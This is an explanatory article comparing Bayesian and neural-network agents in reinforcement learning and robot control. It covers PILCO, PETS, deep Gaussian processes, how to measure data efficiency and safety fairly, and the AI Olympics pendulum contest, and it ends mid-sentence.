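# Bayesian agents and black-box neural networks compared on data efficiency, generalisation, interpretability and safety

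## The four claims and what they compare

A machine that acts, such as a robot arm or a program that plays a video game, needs a rule for choosing actions from its observations. Researchers build such rules in two broadly different ways. A Bayesian agent holds an explicit probability distribution over hypotheses about its world, updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in, and uses the result to choose actions. A black-box neural policy is a neural network that maps observations directly to actions. Training sets its weights, and a person cannot read a meaning from any single weight.

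In their review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) argue that Bayesian inference needs less data, generalises better, is easier to interpret and is safer than "a regular data-driven black-box neural network". They attribute all four advantages, directly or indirectly, to uncertainty quantification, meaning that the agent puts a number on how uncertain it is.

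Other Bayesian researchers make more modest claims. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give two main reasons to use these methods, which are that uncertainty can guide exploration and that designers can encode what they already know in the prior. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for Bayesian methods in the layer of an AI system that decides which model or tool to call next, but concede that the methods' value inside large language models is still unclear.

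### The ratings behind the claim

The comparison mostly takes place within reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects. The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A model-free agent learns good actions directly from reward, while a model-based agent first learns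 a world model, roughly the function T, and plans with it.

Zhou and colleagues use model-free reinforcement learning as the benchmark and rate twelve other families of methods against it, from "poor" to "excellent". Here are eight of the thirteen rows of their table. A dash marks an empty cell. The reviewers see no obvious contribution to generalisation from most of the methods.

| Family, as rated by Zhou and colleagues | Data efficiency | Interpretability | Generalisation | Safety |
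|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (benchmark) | poor | poor | – | poor |
| Model-based | acceptable | good | – | acceptable |
| Model-based Bayesian | acceptable | good | – | acceptable |
| Bayesian optimisation | good | good | – | excellent |
| Bayesian neural networks | good | good | – | acceptable to good |
| Bayesian generative models | good | excellent | good | acceptable to excellent |
| Bayesian meta-learning | excellent | good | excellent | acceptable |
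| Lifelong Bayesian learning | excellent | good | excellent | acceptable |

The ratings in the table are judgements. The review supports each one with a reason and some citations, but never with a score on a common task, and it introduces the top mark for interpretability with the words "here we assume". This is normal for a review, but it means the table is not evidence that Bayesian agents are better than neural networks.

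The second and third rows are identical. If the ratings are right, adding Bayesian inference to a model-based learner changes none of the four properties, and the whole gain over the benchmark comes from having a world model.

Many of the "Bayesian" entries are also neural networks. A Bayesian neural network is an ordinary network with a probability distribution over its weights. The generative models are variational autoencoders and diffusion models, both built from deep networks. Meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks to adapt quickly to a new one, often runs on a recurrent network, and Zhou and colleagues call that variant "black-box". Lifelong learning sorts tasks into clusters with a Bayesian mixture model and then trains a policy for each cluster, which can be model-free. So the rows with the highest marks for data efficiency and generalisation don't clearly separate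 Bayesian methods from neural ones.

Those marks also rest on a debatable way of counting data. Zhou and colleagues rate meta-learning and lifelong learning "excellent" because they reuse policies from earlier tasks, but learning those tasks took data too. Elsewhere in the review, they warn that meta-learned weights can do harm on tasks unlike those in training, which fits poorly with the "excellent" for generalisation. They are more careful about safety in the text than in the abstract, writing that knowing how uncertain a policy is does not establish that the policy is safe.

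### Priors, posteriors and beliefs

Bayes' rule fixes how the probability of a hypothesis h changes when data d arrive:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

The prior p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the data d. The likelihood p(d | h) is the probability of seeing those data if h were true. Dividing the product of the two by p(d) gives the posterior p(h | d) and makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to one. The posterior serves as the prior when the next data come in.

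An agent often cannot observe the full state. A robot's camera, for example, may show the front of a mug but not the handle behind it. This setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent's belief state is its posterior over the possible states, given its past observations and actions. A belief can also range over transition functions, to represent uncertainty about how the world works. The agent can then treat its belief as part of the state and plan over how that belief will change, weighing an action's expected reward against the information it would provide. This gives the best possible policy for the agent's prior, but as *EUBRL* (2025) points out, it is generally intractable to compute, and most work on Bayesian reinforcement learning makes only limited use of the uncertainty it tracks.

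A Bayesian agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues add that it should gather more information only when the expected value of that information exceeds its cost. They acknowledge that good decisions do not require any of this. Many reinforcement learning methods maximise return without using a distribution over hypotheses.

Exact posteriors can be computed only for convenient models. For a Bayesian neural network, p(d) involves an integral over every setting of the weights, which no computer can carry out. In variational approximation, the designer picks a simple family of distributions, often one that treats the weights as independent, and an optimiser searches for the member closest to the true posterior. The method is fast, but it lacks the accuracy guarantees of slower sampling methods, and Zhou and colleagues note that it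 underestimates the posterior's variance. This can make the agent overconfident, which is a problem if the case for using it rests on accurate estimates of its own uncertainty.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, such as the curves that might relate a motor's voltage to a joint's acceleration. For any input it gives a mean prediction and an error bar, which is typically narrow near the data and wide far from them. PILCO, a system that learned to balance a pole from seconds of data, uses a Gaussian process as its world model. The posterior depends strongly on the designer's choice of kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs vary together. Zhou and colleagues also list as limitations heavy computation on large datasets, errors where the noise is not Gaussian, and poor data efficiency when the inputs have many dimensions, although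 data efficiency is one of the four claimed advantages.

Error bars can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more observations can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which remains however much data the agent collects. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives this standard division in similar terms, but several recent papers criticise it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two distinct concepts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects reducibility as the defining feature of epistemic uncertainty. It also proves that ordinary training can destroy the epistemic signal of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is meant to measure that uncertainty. *Position* (2025), which criticises the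 estimation methods, cites cases in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian deep networks collapsed as the networks grew. The distinction is still useful for what follows, but an agent's uncertainty estimates may be poor.

### A worked example: three grasps

Suppose a robot tries a new grip on a mug three times and succeeds each time. Its observed success rate is 3/3 = 1.0, but hardly anyone would conclude from three tries that the grip never fails.

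A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over the unknown success rate. The convenient choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose mean is a/(a + b). After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f), so a and b act like counts of earlier successes and failures. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) uses the same scheme for a simulated learner that chooses between two buttons.

With the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate is equally likely, three successes give the posterior Beta(4, 1) and an estimate of 4/5 = 0.8. A designer who has watched many grips fail might choose the pessimistic prior Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.2. The same three successes then give Beta(5, 8) and an estimate of 5/13, or about 0.385.

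Which estimate is most accurate depends on how often the grip really works on the mug. If it works 40% of the time, three successes in a row were lucky (the chance is 6.4%), and the pessimistic prior gives an almost exactly correct estimate, while the raw frequency is off by 0.6. If it works 90% of the time, the pessimistic estimate is off by more than 0.5. The raw frequency and the uniform prior are then each off by 0.1, so neither Bayesian estimate is more accurate than the raw frequency.

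More data wash the prior out, though slowly. For a grip that succeeds in nine tries out of ten:

| Successes | Raw frequency | Beta(1, 1) prior | Beta(2, 8) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.725 |
| 270 of 300 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.877 |

The bad prior can't be detected from the error bars. After three grasps, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.13 under the pessimistic prior and 0.16 under the uniform prior, so the agent with the pessimistic prior is more confident even though it is badly wrong. That agent puts the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.9 at about three in a million.

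A pessimistic prior can prevent its own correction. Suppose the robot also knows an older grip that works 60% of the time. If it always picks the grip with the higher estimate, the pessimistic prior leads it to return to the old grip. It then never tries the new one again, so it never collects the data that would correct the prior. A planner that valued information might try the new grip a few more times before switching back.

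A Beta(2, 8) prior is a mild case of the problem because it gives some probability to every success rate strictly between 0 and 1, so enough data will correct it. Misspecification is worse because the truth lies outside everything the model or prior allows. For example, if the grip slowly wears out, no fixed success rate is correct, and more data only make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

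The example also separates the designer's knowledge from what Bayesian inference adds, a distinction the four-property claim doesn't make. The accuracy of the 0.385 figure depends mostly on the designer's knowledge of grips. A programmer could get the same figure from the formula (2 + s)/(10 + n), for s successes in n tries, without storing a distribution. Bayesian inference adds the spread around the figure, which only matters if the agent uses it to choose actions.

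### How to measure each property

**Data efficiency** is how little interaction with the task an agent needs to reach a given performance. Comparisons can depend on the unit used to count that interaction. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) imagine a model-based agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode and a model-free agent that finds the goal in 100. The model-based agent does very well in the second episode, so it appears to learn much faster when results are plotted by episode, but the difference may vanish when they are plotted by step. The measure should therefore be the number of steps, or seconds of robot time, until the agent reaches a fixed score.

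**Generalisation** is performance under conditions the agent did not meet in training, and the main measure is the return under those conditions. A standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps, then test on the full range of levels. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the gap only as a supplement, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets of levels and so scores a perfect gap of zero.

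**Interpretability** is the hardest of the four to define. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, say the field has no clear definition of it. Researchers do agree on simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out what a policy will do in a given state. Kohler and colleagues estimate it without human subjects. They train small policies to imitate neural experts, rewrite each one as a plain step-by-step program, and measure its running time per action and its size in bytes. One of their policies, for a car that must climb out of a valley, computes three weighted sums of position and speed and picks the action with the largest, which a person could do with a calculator. They found that no single type of policy best balanced readability and performance across tasks, and they cite the argument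 that a compact neural network can be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep decision tree.

The direct way to test interpretability is to ask people. *ReShap* (2026) shows participants game states together with a policy and asks them to infer the agent's action. It separately asks them to rate their trust in the agent on a five-point scale. Only the inference task bears on interpretability as defined here, since people can trust something they do not understand. Zhou and colleagues rate several methods "good" for interpretability because they quantify uncertainty, but by this standard an error bar contributes little, because a distribution over a million weights is no easier to read than the weights themselves.

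**Safety** is measured by how often, or how badly, the agent breaks a stated limit, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from people. Violations during learning are counted separately from those during later use. A constrained Markov decision process formalises the task as maximising expected return while keeping the expected number or severity of violations below a ceiling. Return has to be reported alongside violations, because a robot could avoid violations by never moving. If a method comes with a guaranteed bound on the probability of violations, the test is whether the observed rate stays within that bound, including when the model's assumptions fail.

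### What makes a comparison fair

Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzle benchmark, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that enough prior knowledge or training data can produce any level of skill, so a score alone shows little about the learner. He proposes fixing a shared set of tasks and a skill threshold that every system can reach, admitting only systems with similar prior knowledge, and seeing which one reaches the threshold with the least experience.

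The comparison therefore requires equal built-in knowledge, which is awkward for Bayesian agents because their selling point is that they make knowledge easy to build in. Chollet defines the built-in share as (H − H₀)/H, where H is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H₀ is the length of the shortest program that solves it when it can draw on the system as it was before training. The share is 0 if the designer supplied nothing relevant and 1 if the designer supplied the answer. He acknowledges that nobody can fully quantify this in practice, and asks instead for an explicit and exhaustive list of what each system starts with. The list would include the kernel, prior and any hand-written equations of motion for a Bayesian agent, and the architecture, reward shaping and simulator for a neural policy.

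The Bayesian agent and the neural network must receive the same total amount of data. That total includes data from pre-training, simulated practice and earlier tasks, whether it was used to train the network's weights or to fit the agent's prior.

Computation has to match as well, because an agent that needs less data may just be using more computation. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) measures this tradeoff for three model-free algorithms by varying the number of learning updates per step of new experience. The tradeoff is regular enough to predict how much data an algorithm will need from how much computation it gets.

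The result of a comparison also depends on the baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the baseline should get at least as much tuning and computation as the new method, and that many apparent improvements shrink or disappear when it does. Patterson and colleagues call the underlying bias the designer's curse, in which people spend months on their own algorithm but use off-the-shelf settings for the baseline.

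A baseline's settings can greatly affect a comparison of data efficiency, though the best-documented example involves no Bayesian agent. SimPLe, a model-based learner, had appeared far more data-efficient on 26 Atari games than Rainbow, a model-free one. But Rainbow's settings came from runs of 50 million interactions, while SimPLe used 102,400. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) changed a few of those settings so that Rainbow learned after every interaction instead of every fourth, began learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000, and looked 20 steps ahead in its reward estimates instead of 3. Even without thorough tuning, Rainbow then matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% better by 100,000, with less computation.

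The length of the test can favour one side too. Patterson and colleagues report that shortening Atari experiments changes the ranking of algorithms dramatically. A prior matters most when data are scarcest, as with the three grasps, so a Bayesian agent should look best in a short test. A fair comparison therefore needs results at several test lengths.

Comparing a Bayesian agent with a strong rival does not show which part of the agent produced its advantage. The most useful comparison for that is with a copy of the agent that has the same model, prior and data but uses a single best guess instead of a distribution. If the copy does as well, the advantage comes from the built-in knowledge.

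## PILCO: learning to balance a pole from seconds of data

PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control) is a model-based reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to control simple machines from seconds of practice. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) introduced the algorithm, and *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) described it more fully. It is a good first case because its creators also tested a version that used the same model and data but left out uncertainty about the model.

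The main task is the cart-pole swing-up, in which a pendulum hangs from a cart that runs along a track. The controller can push the cart left or right with up to 10 newtons, but the pendulum has no motor. The controller has to swing the pendulum up and then keep it balanced upright with the cart in the middle of the track, which no linear controller can do. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

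### Model bias

Model-based learners had a reputation for failing when data were scarce. Deisenroth and Rasmussen attribute this to model bias, which means treating a learned model as if it were the real system. After a few seconds of random pushes, the pendulum has only swung near the bottom. Many functions fit those observations equally well but give different predictions for the top. A learner that picks one of them gets essentially arbitrary predictions there and treats them as certain.

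Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, explain how this damages planning. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors compound, and the last states of a predicted trial may be little better than noise. A planner with a single model still calculates that small changes to the policy would have large effects on those last states. It may then give up real gains early in the trial for later gains that exist only in its predictions.

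Averaging over all the functions that fit the data reduces the problem. Predictions for late in the trial become so spread out that changing the policy hardly affects their expected cost, so the planner mainly optimises the policy for the part of the trial it can predict.

### The algorithm step by step

PILCO starts with one trial of random pushes. For each time step t it records the state x_t, the force u_t and the change in state, Δ_t = x_{t+1} − x_t. It then fits a Gaussian process that predicts the change from the state and force, with a separate process for each of the state variables. The kernel is the squared exponential:

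k(z, z′) = σ_f² × exp(−½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here z combines a state and a force, σ_f² sets the typical size of the changes, and ℓᵢ is a length scale, roughly how far variable i must move before the prediction can change much. PILCO chooses σ_f² and the ℓᵢ by maximising the probability of the observed data. It uses only these single best guesses, so it averages over functions but not over kernel settings.

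Next, PILCO predicts a whole trial under a candidate policy. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over initial states and passes it through the model. The resulting distribution over the next state has no convenient formula. Moment matching replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which PILCO can calculate exactly for this kernel when the input is Gaussian. The new mean and covariance are:

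μ_{t+1} = μ_t + μ_Δ

Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t + Σ_Δ + cov(x_t, Δ_t) + cov(Δ_t, x_t)

Here μ_Δ and Σ_Δ are the mean and covariance of the predicted change. For each state variable, the variance of the change is the sum of the Gaussian process's predictive variance, averaged over the states the machine might be in, and the variance of its mean prediction across those states. PILCO repeats this calculation for every step of the trial, so uncertainty about the model feeds into all later predictions.

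The Gaussian replacement can be badly wrong. Suppose half the predicted paths swing the pendulum up clockwise and half anticlockwise, ending upright at angles of 0 and 2π. The matching Gaussian has a mean of π, which is straight down, and a standard deviation of π. Nearly all of its probability mass gets a high cost, even though every path succeeded. This steers PILCO towards policies whose predicted paths stay together, and Deisenroth and colleagues saw it learn such a policy for a two-link arm.

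PILCO then works out the expected cost of each predicted state. The cost function is

c(x) = 1 − exp(−d² / (2σ_c²))

where d is the distance from the pendulum's tip to its target position and σ_c, the cost width, is 0.25 metres for the simulated cart-pole. The cost is 0 at the target and close to 1 whenever the pendulum is below horizontal.

This cost favours uncertain plans early in learning. In a one-dimensional version with the predicted position centred 1 metre from the target, the expected cost is 0.999 if the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, but 0.91 if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, because the wider distribution reaches the target region. When the prediction is centred on the target, the expected costs are 0.07 and 0.55, so the narrower distribution is better. PILCO therefore explores when it is far from the goal and favours more certain outcomes near it,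 without a separate exploration bonus.

Every step so far has an explicit formula, so PILCO can use the chain rule to calculate how the total expected cost changes with each parameter of the policy. The cart-pole policy has 305 parameters, which describe 50 bell-shaped functions whose weighted sum determines the force. A standard optimiser uses this gradient to adjust the parameters until the expected cost stops falling, which takes computation but no time on the real cart-pole. PILCO then runs the new policy for one trial, adds the data, refits the model and repeats.

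That policy is a radial basis function network, a simple kind of neural network, so only PILCO's model is Bayesian. A person reading the policy's 305 parameters would learn little about what the controller will do.

PILCO also falls short of the ideal Bayesian planner in two ways. It never considers how its beliefs will change as it learns. It also treats uncertainty about the model as fresh noise at each step, although the real dynamics are a single fixed, unknown function. Suppose the model is unsure about a constant drift, with a standard deviation of s per step. After 25 steps the true uncertainty is 25s, but treating the drift as independent noise gives only 5s. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this can make PILCO overconfident. But they say that moment matching usually overestimates uncertainty, and that the predictions in their simulations were usually not overconfident.

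### How fast PILCO learned

On a real cart-pole, PILCO learned to swing up and balance the pendulum from 17.5 seconds of experience. At ten decisions per second, the rate in the simulated version, that is 175 observed transitions. Deisenroth and Rasmussen describe their results as typical, but give only this figure for the real cart-pole.

In more thorough simulated experiments, Deisenroth and colleagues ran PILCO from eight random starting points, with trials of 2.5 seconds. They tested the policy 20 times after each round of learning. A test was a success if the pendulum's tip was close to the target for the last half-second. PILCO succeeded in about 95% of tests after 15 to 20 seconds of experience.

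Deisenroth and colleagues also tried a prediction method that replaces the model's curved mean function with a straight line at each step. It ran five to ten times faster but succeeded in only about 83% of tests. They attribute the lower success rate largely to the method underestimating variance, which left the optimiser stuck in poor solutions.

The same method worked on several other machines:

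| Task | State variables | Experience | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, real | 4 | 17.5 s | – |
| Cart-pole, simulated | 4 | 15–20 s | about 95% |
| Two-link arm swing-up, simulated | 4 | about 50 s | about 95% |
| Unicycle balancing, simulated | 12 | about 30 s | about 93% |
| Block stacking, real $370 arm | 3 | 50 s per block | – |

PILCO needed at most a tenth as much interaction as any earlier method that had learned the cart-pole task from scratch. The earlier figures came from papers published between 1999 and 2010, and two of them were for balancing without the swing-up, which if anything favoured the earlier methods. One of those methods, by Raiko and Tornio, was a variational Bayesian method with a learned model, so being Bayesian was not enough to get PILCO's results.

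### Removing Bayesian averaging

To test whether the averaging mattered, Deisenroth and colleagues ran PILCO on the simulated cart-pole with only the mean of the Gaussian process. They kept the kernel, the cost, the policy and the uncertainty about the initial state. Discarding only the uncertainty about the model reduced average success from 94.52% to 0%.

The stripped-down copy failed because it lacked early data near the top of the swing. There the mean prediction reverts to the prior, which is that the state does not change, and the copy includes no uncertainty about this prediction. Its predicted paths are then essentially arbitrary and end far from the target. The cost function is flat there, so the gradient vanishes and gives the optimiser no direction for improvement.

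This is strong evidence that PILCO needs its uncertainty estimates, but it also suggests that some of the benefit is specific to PILCO's design. A wide prediction gives the optimiser a gradient to follow where the cost function would otherwise be flat. A planner that searched differently might work without the uncertainty estimates.

In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control*, Kamthe and Deisenroth (2018) tested model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of forces, applies only the first, observes the result and plans again. They ran it ten times with the Gaussian process's variance and ten times without, adding every new observation to the model immediately.

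| Planner and task | With model uncertainty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO, cart-pole | 94.52% success | 0% |
| Replanning at every step, cart-pole | 90% after 3 trials (9 s) | 90% after 3 trials (9 s) |
| Replanning at every step, two-link arm | 90% after 6 trials (18 s) | failed completely |

On the cart-pole, frequent replanning made up for the missing uncertainty, and both versions learned in two fewer trials than PILCO. On the two-link arm, the version without uncertainty failed, which Kamthe and Deisenroth attributed to poor exploration. So the 0% result applies to PILCO's way of searching for a policy, but accounting for uncertainty still mattered on the harder task.

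Kamthe and Deisenroth also provide some evidence on safety. They put a wall beside the cart's track and counted the trials in which the cart hit it. When the planner only required the mean predicted position to stay clear of the wall, the cart hit it in 21 of 100 trials. When the planner required a 95% probability of staying clear at each step, the cart hit it in 3. For a two-link arm with a forbidden range of angles, the same change reduced violations from 26 to 11. Accounting for uncertainty clearly helped, but 11 violations in 100 trials is still not very safe. PILCO, which has no built-in way to handle such limits, had 16 violations with the cart and 23 with the arm.

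Gal and colleagues ran a similar test with a neural network as the model. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, and kept it on during prediction so that repeated predictions would differ. They interpret the spread of these predictions as an approximate Bayesian posterior. With a 5% dropout rate, their system matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials and eventually got it 25% lower. Without dropout, the model still made no sense after 75 trials. This test is less clean than the one with Gaussian processes, because removing dropout removes a protection against overfitting as well as the uncertainty estimate.

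Moment matching may have helped PILCO by avoiding a problem with gradients, a benefit unrelated to Bayesian inference. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) kept everything in PILCO except the prediction step, where it replaced moment matching with randomly sampled paths, called particles. The usual way of calculating gradients through these paths failed because small differences in the starting state grew over the long chain of predictions until the gradients pointed in almost random directions. Even millions of particles would not have been enough. With a different gradient calculation, a few hundred were enough to match PILCO.

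Parmas and colleagues conclude that moment matching outperformed particles mainly because it avoided these useless gradients. Both approaches use the same Gaussian process and its uncertainty, so this part of PILCO's success comes from good numerical methods. Gal and colleagues had earlier suggested that moment matching helps by penalising plans whose paths split. Without moment matching, their controller held the pendulum up for half a second and then lost control of it. The two explanations are compatible, but the experiment by Parmas and colleagues is more informative because it changes less.

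### What the designers supplied

Deisenroth and Rasmussen say that PILCO learns without expert knowledge. It did learn without demonstrations, equations of motion or a simulator to practise in, but a full list of its prior knowledge, of the kind Chollet asks for, would still contain several items.

PILCO's most important prior assumption, built into its squared exponential kernel, is that the dynamics are very smooth, so that similar states and forces produce similar changes. This is a good assumption for a swinging pendulum, and it lets PILCO predict what will happen in states it has never visited from a few nearby ones. Without data, the prior prediction is that the state does not change.

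The designers also chose the control frequency of 10 hertz and the cost width of 0.25 metres. They used the pendulum's length to get both to the right order of magnitude, and say they used no other knowledge of the simulated system. The cost width seems not to have been critical, since PILCO could also solve the cart-pole task with a width of a millionth of a metre. Deisenroth and Rasmussen reasonably conclude that a helpful cost function cannot fully explain how quickly PILCO learns.

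The designers also made choices that are easier to overlook. They gave PILCO the four relevant state variables directly, so it did not have to find them in camera images. For the block-stacking arm, a separate program tracked the block by colour and gave PILCO the block's position in three dimensions. The designers also split the tower into one learning problem per block, and they chose the form of the policy and the length of the trials.

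None of this explains the 0% result, because the version of PILCO without uncertainty had the same advantages. It does matter when comparing PILCO with neural networks, because a network that has to learn from images, or that does not assume smooth dynamics, is solving a harder problem.

### The limits of Gaussian processes

PILCO achieves its data efficiency through heavy computation. The computation needed for one prediction step with moment matching grows as n²E²D, where n is the number of observed transitions in the model, E is the number of state variables it predicts, and D is the number of inputs (state variables plus controls). Ten times as much data therefore makes each step a hundred times slower. Moving from the cart-pole, with four state variables and one force, to the unicycle, with twelve state variables and two torques, makes each step about 25 times slower for the same amount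 of data.

The time needed to fit the model grows even faster, with the cube of the amount of data. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse approximation after 300 data points, which is 30 seconds of experience at 10 hertz. In the experiments by Gal and colleagues, 40 trials of PILCO took 20.7 hours on an ordinary processor, although the trials totalled 100 seconds of experience. Their network version took 5.85 hours on a graphics processor.

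The smooth kernel makes PILCO's model less accurate when a robot makes contact with objects. A foot hitting the floor changes the forces on a leg almost instantly, but the model is misspecified for this because it assumes smooth dynamics, so it blurs the impact. PILCO suits machines with few state variables and no sudden contacts, which excludes many of the robots people most want to build.

PILCO is also not guaranteed to find the best policy, because its optimiser finds a local solution that depends on the experience PILCO happened to collect.

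### PETS and ensembles of networks

Neural networks cope well with large datasets and abrupt changes but tend to overfit small ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a system meant to give neural networks some of PILCO's data efficiency.

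PETS trains five networks to predict the next state, each on its own dataset drawn at random, with replacement, from all the transitions observed so far. It uses the networks' disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, and each network also outputs a variance to represent randomness in the world.

To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS simulates 20 particles, each of which moves according to one of the five networks. Unlike PILCO, one version of PETS treats the dynamics as unknown but fixed, by having each particle keep the same network for the whole trial. To choose actions without a policy network, PETS tries many sequences, concentrates its search around the best ones, executes the first action of the best sequence and then replans.

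The main results come from four simulated tasks. On half-cheetah, in which a two-legged figure learns to run, PETS reached high performance with 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two widely used model-free algorithms. PETS matched PPO's final performance on all four tasks in fewer than 100 trials.

The factors of 8 and 125 differ only because the baseline algorithms differ. By these figures, Soft Actor-Critic needed about a sixteenth as many samples as PPO, although neither has a world model or a distribution over hypotheses.

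Whether PETS counts as Bayesian is debatable. It has no explicit prior and never applies Bayes' rule, although Chua and colleagues note that its ensemble can be viewed as an approximate posterior. But it keeps PILCO's central idea of planning with many plausible models instead of one. If PETS works for the same reason as PILCO, the benefit comes from representing uncertainty about the model, and exact Bayesian inference is only one way to do that.

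Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model to see which parts mattered. The full system generally did best, followed by a single network with an output variance, then an ensemble of networks without output variances, then a single network without one. The second-best model came close to the full system even though it does not represent epistemic uncertainty, so predicting a spread of outcomes apparently provided much of the benefit.

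They also ran Gaussian process planners. One based on Kamthe and Deisenroth's method slightly beat PETS on cart-pole but was too slow to run on the larger tasks, which fits the limits described above.

A year later, Moberg, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations*, replaced the ensemble in PETS with other models. On cart-pole, a single network learned poorly, while the three models that estimated epistemic uncertainty did much better. On a task where a seven-joint arm reaches for a target, all four performed about the same, so estimating uncertainty made little difference there.

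This seems to conflict with the results of Chua and colleagues, who found the full ensemble best on every task except cart-pole. The explanation may be that the two groups measured different things. Chua and colleagues compared final performance, and many models may eventually perform well on an easy task like cart-pole. Moberg and colleagues plotted the return in each episode, which also shows how quickly each model learns.

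### Deep Gaussian processes

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Deep Gaussian Processes*, Gadd, Heinonen and colleagues (2020) tried to make Gaussian processes work on half-cheetah. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes, so that each layer stretches or compresses the inputs to the next. The model's predictions can then change smoothly while a foot is in the air and sharply when it lands. Gadd and colleagues combined this model with the same kind of planner as PETS.

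The deep Gaussian process system began earning reward after a single episode of random movement. PETS needed many more interactions to earn any, but it overtook the deep Gaussian process when given many times more data. A ten-episode experiment would therefore have ranked these two systems in the opposite order from a long one. Two planners that used ordinary Gaussian processes earned no reward.

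The comparison has some weaknesses. Gadd and colleagues ran PETS with planning settings comparable to their own, which may not have been the best settings for PETS. They used 5 particles for their method, whereas Chua and colleagues used 20 for PETS. On half-cheetah, they also added a penalty for large back angles to their planner's reward, which builds in knowledge of how a cheetah should run.

A comparison among their own models best shows where the advantage comes from. With one layer and PILCO's squared exponential kernel, the average reward over the first ten episodes of half-cheetah was 359. A rougher kernel, which allows sharper bends in the learned function, raised it to 671. Three layers with the rougher kernel raised it to 1,680. All of these models do Bayesian inference, so the nearly fivefold improvement comes from choosing a prior that better suits the half-cheetah's motion.

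### Data-efficient robot learning in 2025 and 2026

These systems are now between six and fifteen years old, and their scores are a poor guide to what robots can learn today. Researchers are still working on the problems these systems left unsolved. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) studies model uncertainty in reinforcement learning and cites the network version of PILCO as a predecessor. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) applies exploration to soft robots, which are harder to describe with a few state variables than a cart and a pole. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) addresses machines whose behaviour changes over time, whereas PILCO and PETS assume fixed dynamics. MC-PILCO, a direct descendant of PILCO, has competed against neural controllers on real hardware.

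Other researchers start from large networks. π*0.6 (2025) is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and it keeps learning from its own experience. The robot data that human operators collected for the project count towards its data total, just as PILCO's 17.5 seconds included all the data it had ever used.

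## The AI Olympics: Bayesian and neural controllers on one machine

Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared PILCO with results from other researchers' papers. The AI Olympics with RealAIGym, a robotics contest, allows a more direct comparison because every team controls the same kind of machine. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and its partners held it every year from 2023 to 2026. MC-PILCO, a Bayesian descendant of PILCO, won the first edition and half of the second, and a neural network won the other half. Planners that used the machine's known equations of motion and learned no policy won the last two editions.

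### The machine and the scoring

The machine is a double pendulum with two links, 0.2 and 0.3 metres long in the 2024 version. Both joints have motors, but the controller may drive only one, with up to 6 newton metres of torque. It may use the other motor only to cancel friction, with up to 0.5 newton metres. The driven joint is the shoulder in the pendubot and the elbow in the acrobot, which moves like a gymnast on a high bar. The controller must swing the links up from hanging and hold the tip more than 0.45 metres above the mounting point. The motion is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly.

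Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, give the organisers' account of the 2024 edition. Its performance score was

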